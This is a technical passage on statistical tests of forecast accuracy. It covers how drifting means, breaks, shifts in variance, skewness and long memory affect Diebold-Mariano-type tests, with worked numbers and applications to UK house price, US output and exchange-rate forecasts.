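The theorems treat the path of the mean as fixed, and a user has to decide whether that suits the claim. In the earlier example, the candidate's expected advantage switches between +1 and −1 with probability 0.05 each period. Suppose the loss differential also contains independent noise with unit variance. If the question is which forecast was better over these 150 periods, the regimes that occurred are fixed features of the sample, and the modified test correctly removes them from the variance.

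If the question is whether the candidate is better in the long run, the regimes are part of the sampling variation. A sample with more good regimes than bad ones will favour the candidate even if its long-run advantage is zero. Treating the regimes as random raises the long-run variance from 1 to 20. By the kernel arithmetic, when the long-run advantage is zero, the modified test finds the candidate better about 25% of the time, against about 14% for the ordinary test with the same bandwidth. Both rates are unacceptable for a nominal 5% test, and the modification makes the error worse.

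The data can't determine this choice, for the same reason that breaks are hard to tell from long memory, so it has to depend on the claim being made. A forecaster who wants to report that a method was more accurate over 1991–2023 can use local demeaning, but one who claims that it is more accurate in general has to treat regime changes as noise.

### UK house prices and U.S. output

Harvey and colleagues apply both tests to forecasts of UK house price growth for the 132 quarters from 1991 to 2023. The benchmark is an autoregression, and the candidate uses past growth in the rent-to-price ratio. Both models are estimated on rolling windows of 48 quarters.

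At one quarter ahead, under absolute error, the one-sided p-value for the claim that the benchmark autoregression is more accurate than the rent-price model falls from 0.211 with the ordinary test to 0.036 with the modified one. This is the largest change in the reported results. The p-value for the opposite claim, that the rent-price model is more accurate, rises from 0.789 to 0.964.

At longer horizons the evidence favours the candidate, and the p-values below are for that claim.

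| Quarters ahead | Absolute error: ordinary test | Modified test | Squared error: ordinary test | Modified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0.055 |

The modified test gives a smaller p-value in all eight comparisons, but it changes the one-sided decision at 5% in only two, the three-quarter-ahead forecasts under absolute error and the four-quarter-ahead forecasts under squared error.

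Harvey and colleagues attribute the smaller p-values to drift, which they measure by dividing the estimated variance of the mean path by the modified long-run variance. This ratio is 2.68 at the one-quarter horizon under absolute error and between 0.36 and 0.85 at the longer horizons. The ratio is positive even when the true mean is constant, because the local average still varies. In that case, the kernel arithmetic gives about 0.25 for about 150 independent observations and about 0.5 when first-order autocorrelation is 0.8. The one-quarter result is therefore good evidence of drift. The ratios at longer horizons could reflect persistent noise instead, in which case the smaller p-values would partly be size distortion.

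Their second application compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters with an autoregression for U.S. output growth from 1982 to 2019. The ratios are mostly between 0.23 and 0.31, as a constant mean would produce, and the two tests mostly agree. They differ most at the five-quarter horizon under squared error, where the ratio is 1.18 and the one-sided p-value in the survey's favour falls from 0.065 to 0.008.

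### Tests that look for the change itself

An average can hide a pattern that matters. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test computes the Diebold-Mariano statistic in a rolling window of $m$ observations and takes its largest value:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1} d_j .$$

A two-sided test uses the largest $|F_t|$, and a one-sided test uses the largest $F_t$. The critical value depends on the window's share of the evaluation period. The one-sided 5% value exceeds 1.645 because the maximum is taken over many windows, and it is about 2.55 in large samples if the window covers half the period. This follows from the known distribution of the maximum of a Brownian motion's increments.

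Searching over windows reduces power when the candidate's advantage is constant. Suppose the true advantage is 2.5 standard errors of the full-sample mean. With a known variance, the ordinary one-sided test has 80% power and the fluctuation test with half-length windows has about 65%. In the example with a step from −0.5 to 0.5, the average advantage is zero, but the statistic for the last 75 observations centres on $0.5\sqrt{75} = 4.3$ if the variance is known, so the fluctuation test would detect the candidate's later advantage more than 95% of the time.

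Rossi recommends Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test for small, continuous changes and their one-time reversal test for a large, sudden one. The reversal test statistic is the square of the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic plus the largest statistic for a break in the mean, searched over the middle 70% of the period. Because it adds squares, it doesn't show which forecast is more accurate. To draw a one-sided conclusion, a user has to look at the averages before and after the break, whose date is estimated from the same data. *Implementing tests for forecast evaluation in the presence of instabilities* (Rossi and Soupre, 2017) provides the Stata command `giacross` for comparing forecasts with these methods.

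#### The variance estimate again

The fluctuation test also divides by a long-run variance, and the usual estimate again subtracts the full-sample average. Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, found that Giacomini and Rossi's favourable power results depended on using the ordinary sample variance, which assumes that the loss differentials have no autocorrelation. This assumption is dangerous because neglected autocorrelation can make the tests reject a true null far too often. In simulations with an autocorrelation of 0.75 and a variance estimate fixed at two lags, all the tests rejected a true null nearly 70% of the time.

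In the step example, a HAC estimate reduces the test's power. A Bartlett bandwidth of $B = 8$ lowers the last window's statistic from 4.3 to about 2.5, and the test detects the advantage only about half the time. With $B = 16$, the statistic is about 1.9 and the test rarely detects the advantage. A larger step raises the statistic only to a limit, because the drift term comes to dominate the variance and the statistic approaches $\sqrt{75/B}$, which is about 3.1 for $B = 8$ and 2.2 for $B = 16$. Since 2.2 is below the critical value of 2.55, a test with the wider bandwidth would miss even a very large break.

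Martins and Perron simulated a design in which the outcome's response to a predictor changes sign at some point in the evaluation period. The candidate forecast uses the predictor, with a coefficient from a rolling regression, and the benchmark forecast is always zero. They chose the bandwidth from the data. The table shows the fluctuation test's highest two-sided power across all break sizes.

| Date of break (share of period) | Window (share of period) | Highest power, fluctuation test |
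|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.3 | about 90% |
| 1/3 | 0.7 | about 37% |
| 2/3 | 0.3 | about 85%, falling to about 70% for larger breaks |
| 2/3 | 0.7 | about 15% |

The one-time reversal test reached only about 55% to 60% with the earlier break and came close to 100% with the later one.

They instead test whether the mean changes at all. The null is $\mu_t = c$, where the constant $c$ need not be zero. A sup-Wald test searches for the single break that most reduces the sum of squared deviations, and the UDmax test allows up to five breaks. Both estimate the long-run variance after subtracting a separate mean for each segment, which removes the drift from the denominator, much as local demeaning does. The power of the UDmax test rose steadily towards 100% in every case.

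Neither test can detect a constant advantage, so Martins and Perron suggest first testing for a change and, if none is found, running a standard test of equal accuracy. They say this has a nominal size slightly below 5%, because $0.95 \times 0.05 = 4.75\%$. But 4.75% is only the chance of a false rejection at the second step. The chance of some false finding, either a spurious change or a spurious difference, is about 9.75% if the steps are independent. The procedure also stops too early for a one-sided user, who still needs the modified test of average accuracy because finding a change in relative accuracy doesn't show whether the candidate was better on average.

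#### The pound and the dollar

Rossi compares forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate from uncovered interest parity, which predicts the change in an exchange rate from the gap between two countries' interest rates, with those from a random walk benchmark. Over the whole period, the parity forecast is slightly less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.0249 against 0.0245 for the random walk. Using a fluctuation test, she nevertheless finds that the parity forecast was more accurate in the mid-1980s, though not afterwards.

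Martins and Perron re-examined Giacomini and Rossi's version of this comparison using a HAC estimate, and the fluctuation test was then barely significant, in favour of the random walk. When they corrected the losses for the noise that estimated coefficients add to the parity forecast, the fluctuation test barely favoured parity, while the sup-Wald and UDmax tests found a highly significant change, which the sup-Wald test dated to September 1990. The corrected loss differential averaged 0.0002 in parity's favour before that date and −0.00004 afterwards, but the test of equal accuracy on the earlier period alone gave a t-statistic of 0.33.

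There is evidence that relative accuracy changed, but little that the candidate was ever better, which is what a one-sided claim requires. The 1980s episode is weak evidence that it was.

#### Shorter windows

A fluctuation test with a long window can also miss short episodes of unequal accuracy. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, use windows that grow with the sample but become a vanishing share of it. After rescaling, the largest statistic then has a different limiting distribution, the Gumbel, and the critical values have a closed form. In their simulations, the older critical values were unreliable for relatively small windows.

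The main reason for choosing short windows was estimation error. A forecaster's estimated coefficients differ from the true ones, and the effect on a test can depend on the model and the estimation sample, which outsiders rarely know. Over a short window, this error is small relative to the ordinary noise in the losses, so the test keeps its correct size without that information. However, the test then compares the forecasting models at their true coefficients, so it does not show whose published forecasts have lower losses.

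In their application, the Survey of Professional Forecasters typically beat autoregressive and no-change forecasts mainly in recessions, and was comparable to them in calmer times. They say that tests of averages often don't detect this pattern.

Rolling-window tests are also more sensitive than the full-sample test to a changing variance, because a window in a volatile period has a larger spread than the critical value allows for. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* proposes bootstrap versions of the fluctuation test and two cumulative-sum tests.

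Other tests are used to detect whether a single forecast has deteriorated. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as performance outside the estimation sample that is significantly worse than performance within it. Perron and Yamamoto (2021) extend this approach by searching over possible dates for the change. These tests can't replace a comparison of the candidate with the benchmark, because both forecasts may have broken down.

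### When to prefer a test for change

A test for change is the better choice when the user wants to know when a candidate forecast helps, or suspects that its good and bad periods cancel out. Rossi gives an example of such cancellation in the errors of a single forecaster, the Federal Reserve, whose inflation forecasts were too low during the 1970s and too high for long afterwards. Because these errors offset each other, a standard test for bias over the whole period gives a p-value of 0.81, while a rolling version of the test rejects the hypothesis of no bias.

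If the decision depends on total loss over the period, or if the user expects a steady advantage, the average loss differential is what matters, and searching across windows only reduces power. A user who also wants to know when the advantage arose can use the average test as the main test and report the rolling statistics descriptively.

A one-sided fluctuation test is particularly easy to misread because it can reject in favour of a candidate that was worse on average but better for one stretch. The same test with the two forecasts' roles reversed might also reject, and both rejections could be correct.

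### A past average and the next period

Suppose the candidate's expected advantage was 0.7 in the first half of the period and −0.3 in the second. Its average advantage is 0.2, and with 150 unit-variance observations a test that uses the true variance rejects the null of no average advantage 79% of the time. The rejection is correct, but if the later regime continues, someone who adopts the candidate because of the test will do worse by 0.3 a period on average.

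The UK house price forecasts may be such a case. At one quarter ahead under absolute error, the estimated mean path favours the autoregression early on, stays close to zero for most of the period and favours the rent-price model near the end. Under the modified test, the autoregression is still better on average.

Giacomini and White distinguish evaluation from selection in their working paper, arguing that the usual tests of predictive ability are not necessarily useful for choosing the method that will do better in future. They propose first testing whether current information predicts the loss differential and, if it does, using that information to predict the next loss differential and choose the forecast with the lower expected loss. *Forecast evaluation tests* makes the same distinction, and ranks models by the estimated probability that one will have the smaller loss in the next period.

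The survey's advantage in recessions shows why current information matters. Suppose a candidate forecast's loss is 1.0 lower than the benchmark's in recession quarters and 0.1 higher in all others. If a fifth of the quarters in a period are recessions, the candidate's average advantage is 0.12. But if the chance of a recession next quarter is only 5%, its expected advantage is −0.045, so the benchmark is the better choice. The candidate is better once the chance exceeds about 9%.

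Without a useful predictor, the user can base the decision on recent observations, but this makes the estimate less precise. If the loss differentials are independent with unit variance, the standard error of their mean is 0.16 for the last 40 observations and 0.08 for all 150. A one-sided 5% test then has 80% power when the true advantage is about 0.39 using the last 40 observations, compared with 0.20 using the full sample.

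## Changing variance, heavy tails and skewness

Even if the loss differential has a constant mean, its variance may change over time, and its distribution may be heavy-tailed or skewed. Skewness is a bigger problem for a one-sided test than for a two-sided one.

### Volatility clustering and lasting shifts

In a series with volatility clustering, calm and turbulent periods alternate. The usual model is GARCH(1,1), in which the series is $x_t = \sigma_t z_t$ with independent shocks $z_t$ of variance 1, and

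$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \omega + \alpha x_t^2 + \beta\sigma_t^2 .$$

If $\alpha+\beta<1$, the conditional variance tends to return to $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$ after a shock. The unconditional variance is the same at every date, so the series is covariance stationary.

A lasting shift in variance means the loss differential is not covariance stationary. U.S. output and inflation became much less volatile in the mid-1980s, and *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* shows the effect on a loss differential. The benchmark is a no-change forecast of output growth one quarter ahead, and the candidate is the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Under squared loss, the standard deviation of the loss differential was 60.6 from 1969 to 1984, 5.5 from 1985 to 2006 and 14.0 from 2007 to 2017. If we ignore autocorrelation, the first 61 of the 191 quarters account for about 95% of the variance of the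 full-sample average.

In short samples, persistent GARCH volatility is hard to distinguish from a lasting change in variance. With $\alpha+\beta=0.99$, a volatility shock takes about 69 periods to fade by half, so 250 observations may contain only two or three turbulent spells. One check for changing variance applies the cumulative-sum test for a changing mean to the squared deviations $(d_t-\bar d)^2$. In simulations in *Fixed-b Inference in the Presence of Time-Varying Volatility* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse, 2016), this check had limited power with 100 observations.

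### Why a HAC estimate still works

Write the loss differential as $d_t = \mu + h_t v_t$, where $v_t$ is stationary with short memory and a long-run variance of 1, and $h_t$ is a slowly changing scale. At short lags $h_t$ and $h_{t-k}$ are nearly equal, so the sample autocovariance at lag $k$ is close to

$$\hat\gamma(k) \approx \left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^2\right)\gamma_v(k).$$

Summing over lags gives the average of $h_t^2$, which is the average long-run variance over the evaluation period. Under the same approximation, the variance of $\sqrt T\,\bar d$ has the same value. A HAC estimator therefore estimates the right quantity, provided the mean is constant, memory is short, and the bandwidth grows more slowly than the sample size.

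Volatility clustering is even easier to handle, because the variance has one long-run level. Harvey and colleagues note that dependence in stationary GARCH models decays exponentially, so the central limit theorem in their paper on equal average accuracy covers these models. The theorem also allows lasting variance shifts, and its only tail condition is that some absolute moment of $d_t$ above the second is finite.

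### Why fixed-smoothing critical values can fail

Fixed-smoothing theory assumes that the noise in $d_t$ accumulates evenly over the sample. Under that assumption, the unknown scale of the noise appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the statistic and cancels. After a lasting variance shift, the noise accumulates mostly in the volatile stretch, and the variance estimate in the denominator depends on where in the sample that stretch falls.

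The large-sample average of the long-run variance estimate is easy to calculate at the widest Bartlett bandwidth, $B=T$, because the estimate then equals $\frac{2}{T^2}\sum_k S_k^2$, where $S_k$ is the cumulative sum of deviations from $\bar d$. The table gives this average as a share of the true average long-run variance.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|
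| Constant | 33% |
| 1, then 5 in the last fifth of the period | 47% |
| 5 in the first fifth, then 1 | 47% |
| 5 in the middle fifth, 1 otherwise | 20% |

The published critical value is large because it was calculated for a variance estimate that averages 33% of the true value. A volatile stretch at either end of the sample makes the estimate larger than expected, so the test rejects too rarely, while one in the middle makes it smaller.

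Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse simulated all of these variance paths. Their tests are one-sided, which is unusual in this literature. They used a nominal level of 10%, samples of 100 to 500 observations and 5,000 replications. The fixed-smoothing test rejected too rarely in most cases, and more so at wider bandwidths. The exception was the path with a volatile middle, at wide bandwidths. The errors persisted at 500 observations.

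Casini (2021), in *The Fixed-b Limiting Distribution and the ERP of HAR Tests Under Nonstationarity*, proves that when the variance changes, the size error with the standard fixed-smoothing critical values does not vanish as $T$ grows. A user could estimate the variance path and compute the correct critical values, but the error would then shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/T$ when the variance is constant. Casini concludes that a consistent HAC estimate with normal critical values is theoretically preferable when the variance changes.

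The theory doesn't settle what to do with 100 observations. In simulations by Demetrescu and colleagues, the HAC test with normal critical values rejected far too often at that sample size when autocorrelation was strong. A rejection that holds under fixed-smoothing critical values is usually credible, because tests using those values tend to reject too rarely in this setting.

The ordinary test is similarly conservative in the earlier simulations of a moving mean. Harvey and colleagues also ran those simulations with a constant mean of zero and a standard deviation that moves quickly from 1 to a new level. They used 150 independent normal observations and took the critical values from simulations with constant variance. Each cell gives the two-sided rejection rates of the ordinary test and the locally demeaned test, in that order, at a nominal 5% level.

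| New standard deviation | Change after 25% of the period | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2.6%, 7.9% | 4.0%, 6.3% | 4.6%, 5.5% |
| 1/3 | 3.9%, 6.4% | 4.3%, 5.9% | 4.7%, 5.3% |
| 3 | 4.8%, 5.3% | 4.4%, 5.7% | 3.9%, 6.3% |
| 6 | 4.6%, 5.4% | 4.0%, 6.2% | 2.6%, 7.8% |

The noise is symmetric, so the one-sided rates at a nominal 2.5% are half of these, or 1.3% to 2.4% for the ordinary test and about 2.7% to 4.0% for the locally demeaned one. The largest errors occur when the volatile stretch covers only a quarter of the period. In the top left cell, 92% of the noise variance comes from about 38 observations. If their average is far from zero by chance, it moves $\bar d$ and also looks like a shift in the mean, which raises the ordinary variance estimate in the samples where the test might otherwise reject. Local demeaning removes this effect on the variance estimate, but the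 estimate still rests on few effective observations and is noisier than the critical values are designed for.

### Two tests that survive a variance shift

Demetrescu and colleagues recommend the wild bootstrap, which finds critical values for the variance path in the data:

1. Draw independent random multipliers $r_t$ with mean zero and variance 1.
2. Form the artificial series $r_t(d_t-\bar d)$, which has the same pattern of volatility as the data and a mean of zero.
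3. Compute the Diebold-Mariano statistic for the artificial series, with the same kernel and bandwidth.
4. Repeat many times, and use the 95% quantile as the one-sided 5% critical value.

The wild bootstrap multipliers remove the autocorrelation in $d_t$. This does not matter in large samples because the statistic's limiting distribution depends on the variance path but not on short-memory autocorrelation. In the simulations, the wild bootstrap kept size near 10%, apart from mild excesses with strong autocorrelation, short samples and narrow bandwidths. It also had the highest power overall. The suggested bandwidth is about 40% of the sample.

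*Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* uses that bandwidth in one-sided tests that compare the survey with no-change forecasts of output growth. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the wild bootstrap rejects at the 1% level, while the standard fixed-smoothing critical values reject only at 10%. The volatile period came first here, so the calculation above predicts that the standard test is overcautious.

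The block t-test is simpler and allows the block averages to have different variances. Bakirov and Székely proved that the two-sided t-test then rejects no more often than its nominal level, if the averages are independent and normal with mean zero. Demetrescu and colleagues call the approach restrictive because this guarantee stops at a nominal level of 8.3%, but the theorem also covers the 10% level with 14 blocks or fewer. The guarantee therefore holds for a one-sided 5% test with five blocks, which has the same cut-off as a two-sided 10% test.

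### Changing error variances also move the mean

An example from Harvey and colleagues gives a formula for the earlier point that changing error variances can move the mean loss differential. Both forecasts have normal errors with mean zero, correlation $\rho$ and changing variances $\sigma_{Bt}^2$ for the benchmark and $\sigma_{Ct}^2$ for the candidate. Under squared loss,

$$E(d_t) = \sigma_{Bt}^2-\sigma_{Ct}^2, \qquad \mathrm{var}(d_t) = 2(\sigma_{Bt}^4+\sigma_{Ct}^4) - 4\rho^2\sigma_{Bt}^2\sigma_{Ct}^2 .$$

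If the two error variances are equal at every date, the mean of $d_t$ stays at zero however much they change. Doubling both error variances quadruples the variance of $d_t$.

When the two forecasts are not equally accurate, changes in error variance can also change the mean loss differential. Suppose the candidate's error variance is always 10% below the benchmark's. Its expected advantage under squared-error loss is then $0.1\,\sigma_{Bt}^2$, which doubles when the benchmark's error variance doubles. This drift in the mean inflates a HAC estimate of the long-run variance and reduces the test's power.

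### Estimating the variance to gain power

The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test gives every period equal weight, although periods in which the loss differential has low variance provide more information about a constant advantage of one forecast over the other. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Tests for equal forecast accuracy under heteroskedasticity*, propose two tests that use an estimate of how this variance changes over time. They show, in theory and in simulations, that these tests can have more power than the ordinary test when the variance changes.

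The power gained from such an estimate could depend heavily on how the candidate's advantage varies with the standard deviation. Suppose the loss differentials are independent, with standard deviation 1 in the first half of the sample and 4 in the second, and the candidate has a constant advantage of 1.5 standard errors of the ordinary mean. With known variances, the ordinary one-sided 5% test has 44% power. Dividing each $d_t$ by its standard deviation before averaging raises power to 86%, and weighting by the inverse of the variance raises it to 94%. If the advantage instead grows in proportion to the standard deviation, dividing by the standard deviation raises power only from 44% to 54%.

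Harvey, Leybourne and Zu apply their tests to competing forecasts of changes in the dollar-sterling exchange rate and find more evidence of unequal accuracy than the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test. Either greater power or a change in what the test measures would produce this result.

Weighting can change the hypothesis. A weighted test is a test of whether $\sum w_t\mu_t$ is positive, where $w_t$ are the weights. This sum has the same sign as the ordinary average if the advantage is constant, including when it is zero. If the mean varies over time, the signs can differ, as in the earlier example of a candidate ahead by 1 in a calm half and behind by 1 in a turbulent half. If the candidate is instead behind by 1.5 in the turbulent half, it is worse by 0.25 on average. With 100 observations and the same standard deviations of 1 and 4, dividing by the standard deviation gives a statistic centred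 on about 3.1, and the one-sided test rejects in favour of the candidate 93% of the time. Weighting therefore suits only users who are willing to assume that the sign of the advantage is constant, and who state this beforehand.

Standardising also reduces power in a way that the calculation with known variances does not capture. Dividing by $h_t$ turns a constant advantage $\mu$ into $\mu/h_t$, which varies over time and inflates the variance estimate. Demetrescu and colleagues show that under fixed-smoothing theory the statistic approaches a constant as the advantage grows, so the test may never reject. A related method, which stretches and compresses time until the variance looks constant, had no power against large advantages in several of their simulations.

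### Heavy tails

A variance shift can give a histogram heavy tails. If half a sample is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half is normal with a standard deviation of 4, the whole sample has a kurtosis of 5.3, against 3 for a normal distribution. Demetrescu and Kruse-Becher (2023), in *Is U.S. real output growth really non-normal?*, point out that normality tests reject such mixtures, and they standardise the data locally before testing. The Diebold-Mariano test remains valid for this mixture in large samples, but that does not carry over to tails so heavy that the variance is infinite.

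Under squared loss, the loss differential is linear in the outcome, so if the gap between the forecasts is bounded, a finite variance of the outcome is enough. This condition is mild for output growth or inflation, but much less so for volatility forecasts, where the outcome is often a squared return, whose variance involves the fourth moment of returns.

In a GARCH(1,1) model with normal shocks, the fourth moment comes from squaring the recursion $\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+\sigma_t^2(\alpha z_t^2+\beta)$ and taking expectations. The coefficient on $E(\sigma_t^4)$ is

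$$E(\alpha z_t^2+\beta)^2 = 3\alpha^2+2\alpha\beta+\beta^2,$$

and the fourth moment is finite only if this is below 1. With $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.89$, values typical of daily returns, it is 1.0001, so the fourth moment is just infinite. With $\beta=0.88$ it is 0.980, and returns have a kurtosis of about 6.1.

The boundary is less sharp in practice than in theory, because the normal approximation worsens gradually as the coefficient approaches 1 and no sample can separate 1.0001 from 0.9999. Treating the gap between the forecasts as bounded is also optimistic. If two volatility forecasts differ by a fixed percentage, the gap grows with $\sigma_t^2$ and the variance of $d_t$ involves $E(\sigma_t^8)$. The variance is then finite only if the eighth moment of returns is finite, and that moment is infinite even with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.88.

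One remedy is to use a loss function that scales the outcome by the forecast. An example is QLIKE, $L = \log f + r^2/f$, where $f$ is the variance forecast and $r$ is the return. If the forecasts track volatility, $r^2/f$ is roughly a squared standardised shock, whose moments are usually finite. The test then compares accuracy under QLIKE, which may rank the forecasts differently from squared error.

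Even with finite moments, one extreme observation can dominate the test statistic. For example, 151 loss differentials with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 give a statistic of 2.46. Adding one quarter with a differential of 50 in the candidate's favor raises the mean to 0.53 but lowers the statistic to 1.57, so the test no longer rejects. As a single value grows without limit, the t-statistic approaches +1 or −1, depending on the value's sign. Harvey and colleagues ended their U.S. comparison before the pandemic because growth forecasts were unreliable during it. That choice is sensible if the claim concerns ordinary times, but this restriction should be stated.

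### Skewness and the one-sided test

Skewness measures lopsidedness. It is positive when rare large values lie above the mean, and negative when they lie below it. For $T$ independent observations with skewness $\kappa$, the first-order expansion for the one-sided rejection rate under equal accuracy is

$$P(DM>z) \approx 1-\Phi(z) - \frac{\kappa\,(2z^2+1)}{6\sqrt T}\,\phi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. At $z=1.645$ the last term is $0.110\,\kappa/\sqrt T$.

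| Observations | One-sided size, skewness +2 | One-sided size, skewness −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 400 | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The error arises because positive skewness makes the sample mean and its standard error move together. A sample that contains a rare large value has a high mean but also a high standard error, which keeps the statistic small. A sample without one has a low mean and a low standard error, which makes the statistic strongly negative. Too few statistics therefore fall in the upper tail and too many in the lower tail.

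In a two-sided test, the errors in the two tails largely cancel because the correction term is the same at $z$ and $-z$. With 100 observations and a skewness of +2, the expansion implies that a two-sided 5% test rejects 0.8% of the time in the upper tail and 4.2% in the lower tail, which still adds up to 5%. A simulation that reports only two-sided rates can therefore make a test look accurate when its one-sided size is wrong, and halving the published rate does not give the one-sided size.

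Skewed losses do not necessarily make the loss differential $d_t$ skewed. If swapping the two forecasts' errors leaves their joint distribution unchanged, $d_t$ is symmetric about zero. It becomes skewed when, for example, the candidate has the same average loss as the other forecast but is slightly better most of the time and occasionally much worse. The skewness is then negative, and the one-sided test rejects equal accuracy in the candidate's favour too often.

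Forecasts of extreme losses are a natural setting for these problems. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) applies the Diebold-Mariano test to such forecasts and separately counts rejections in favour of the worse forecast, which it calls type III errors. In a one-sided test of a candidate that is actually worse, such a rejection is a false positive.

Suppose an incautious candidate gains 1 on 99% of days and loses 99 on the remaining 1%, independently from day to day. The expected loss differential is zero and the skewness is about −9.8. A sample of 500 days contains five losses on average. The one-sided test at a nominal 5% rejects whenever the sample contains two or fewer, which happens 12.3% of the time. If the cautious forecast is the candidate instead, the test rejects only 1.3% of the time. The expansion gives 9.9% and 0.2%, so it is only a rough guide when skewness is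 this strong. The cancellation also fails, since the two-sided test at 5% rejects 12.9% of the time.

Nearly all of the samples that wrongly favour the incautious forecast contain one or two very large losses, which are obvious on a plot. When a result depends on so few losses, using a normal critical value is not justified, even if the sample also includes many ordinary days. The wild bootstrap with normal multipliers doesn't help, because it makes the artificial series symmetric. Other bootstrap schemes can correct part of the error.

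## Long memory

The remedies for breaks and changing variance don't help with long memory, because a loss differential can have long memory even if its mean and variance are constant. Kruse and colleagues work out how long memory arises in a loss differential, prove that the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test fails when it does, and compare two tests that allow for long memory.

### How long memory reaches the loss differential

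Some forecast targets, such as stock-market volatility, have long memory themselves. Whether the loss differential inherits it depends on the forecast errors. Write each error as its average $\beta$, which is the forecast's bias, plus a remainder $u_t$ that averages zero. Under squared loss,

$$d_t = (\beta_B^2-\beta_C^2) + 2\left(\beta_B u^B_t - \beta_C u^C_t\right) + (u^B_t)^2 - (u^C_t)^2 .$$

The terms in $u_t$ itself appear only if a forecast is biased, and they have the same memory as the error. The squared terms have less memory. For a normally distributed series, the autocovariance of $u_t^2$ at lag $k$ is $2\gamma(k)^2$. Since $\gamma(k)$ decays like $k^{2\delta-1}$, its square decays like $k^{4\delta-2}$, which corresponds to memory $2\delta - 1/2$. If $\delta$ is below 1/4, the squares have short memory. When a series has several components, the one with the longest memory dominates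 at long lags.

The memory of the error depends on how the forecast follows the target. If the forecast moves one for one with the target's persistent component, that component drops out of the error, but if it moves only half as much, half of the component remains. Will (2018), in *Essays on Robust Long Memory Inference*, calls the first case balanced and the second unbalanced common long memory.

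Suppose the target has $\delta = 0.4$, and the candidate is unbiased with short-memory errors. The memory of the loss differential then depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Memory of its error | Loss differential, biased benchmark | Loss differential, unbiased benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the target one for one | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Constant forecast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the top row, a HAC estimate works when there is no constant bias, because the loss differential has short memory, but fails when a bias raises $\delta$ to 0.2. In the bottom row, the loss differential has a lot of memory even when the benchmark is unbiased, because squaring a series with $\delta = 0.4$ only lowers $\delta$ to 0.3. The constant 2% inflation forecast discussed earlier is such a benchmark.

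Subtracting one loss from the other can cancel some of the memory. If both forecasts have the same bias $\beta$, the linear terms reduce to $2\beta(u^B_t-u^C_t)$, which depends on the difference between the forecasts but not on the target. If neither forecast is biased, the squared target appears in both losses and cancels. For a target with memory $\delta = 0.4$ and two forecasts with memory 0.3 and 0.35 that share none of the target's memory, Kruse and colleagues' formulas give a loss differential with memory 0.4 if the biases differ, 0.35 if they are equal but not zero, and 0.25 if both are zero.

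These results assume squared loss and stationary, normally distributed series. Exact unbiasedness is rare in practice, because errors in estimated coefficients bias forecasts. Kruse and colleagues also cite the VIX, an index of the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next month. It overpredicts realized volatility on average, and the difference between the two has an estimated $\delta$ of 0.2.

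Long horizons can cause the same problem even without bias. The error of an optimal $h$-step forecast is a moving average whose coefficients, up to lag $h-1$, are the same as the target's. If the target has long memory, the error therefore resembles a long-memory series more closely as $h$ grows. For the simplest long-memory model with $\delta = 0.4$, the long-run variance of the optimal 22-step error is about 10 times its ordinary variance, whereas the two are equal for the one-step error. The error has short memory at any fixed horizon, but a user with a short evaluation period could not distinguish it from a long-memory series.

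### Why the ordinary test fails

The failure follows from comparing two variances. If $\gamma(k)\approx Gk^{2\delta-1}$ at long lags, adding up the autocovariances gives

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar d) \approx \frac{2}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac kT\right)Gk^{2\delta-1} \approx \frac{G}{\delta(1+2\delta)}\,T^{2\delta-1}.$$

The Bartlett estimate, as shown earlier, targets the variance of a sum of $B$ consecutive observations divided by $B$. The same calculation with $B$ in place of $T$ gives

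$$\hat\sigma^2_B \approx \frac{G}{\delta(1+2\delta)}\,B^{2\delta}.$$

Under equal accuracy, the variance of the Diebold-Mariano statistic is $T\,\mathrm{var}(\bar d)/\hat\sigma^2_B$, so its standard deviation is

$$\left(\frac TB\right)^{\delta}.$$

With 2,000 observations, the common Newey-West rule sets $B=8$. If $\delta=0.3$, the test statistic's standard deviation is $250^{0.3}=5.2$ instead of 1. The one-sided test then rejects when a standard normal variable exceeds $1.645/5.2=0.31$, which happens 38% of the time, and the two-sided test rejects 71% of the time.

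The next table gives one-sided rejection rates from this formula at a nominal 5% level, assuming the estimate equals its target and the sample mean is normally distributed.

| $\delta$ | $T=200$, $B=5$ | $T=2{,}000$, $B=8$ | $T=2{,}000$, $B=59$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 17% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 38% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 43% | 34% |

The longer bandwidth $1.3\sqrt T$ in the last column reduces false rejections, but with 2,000 observations the test still rejects a true null at least as often as it does with 200 observations and a short bandwidth.

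As $T/B$ grows, the statistic's distribution spreads out until nearly all of it lies outside ±1.96, with half of it above zero. The two-sided rejection rate therefore approaches 100% and the one-sided rate approaches 50%, as stated earlier.

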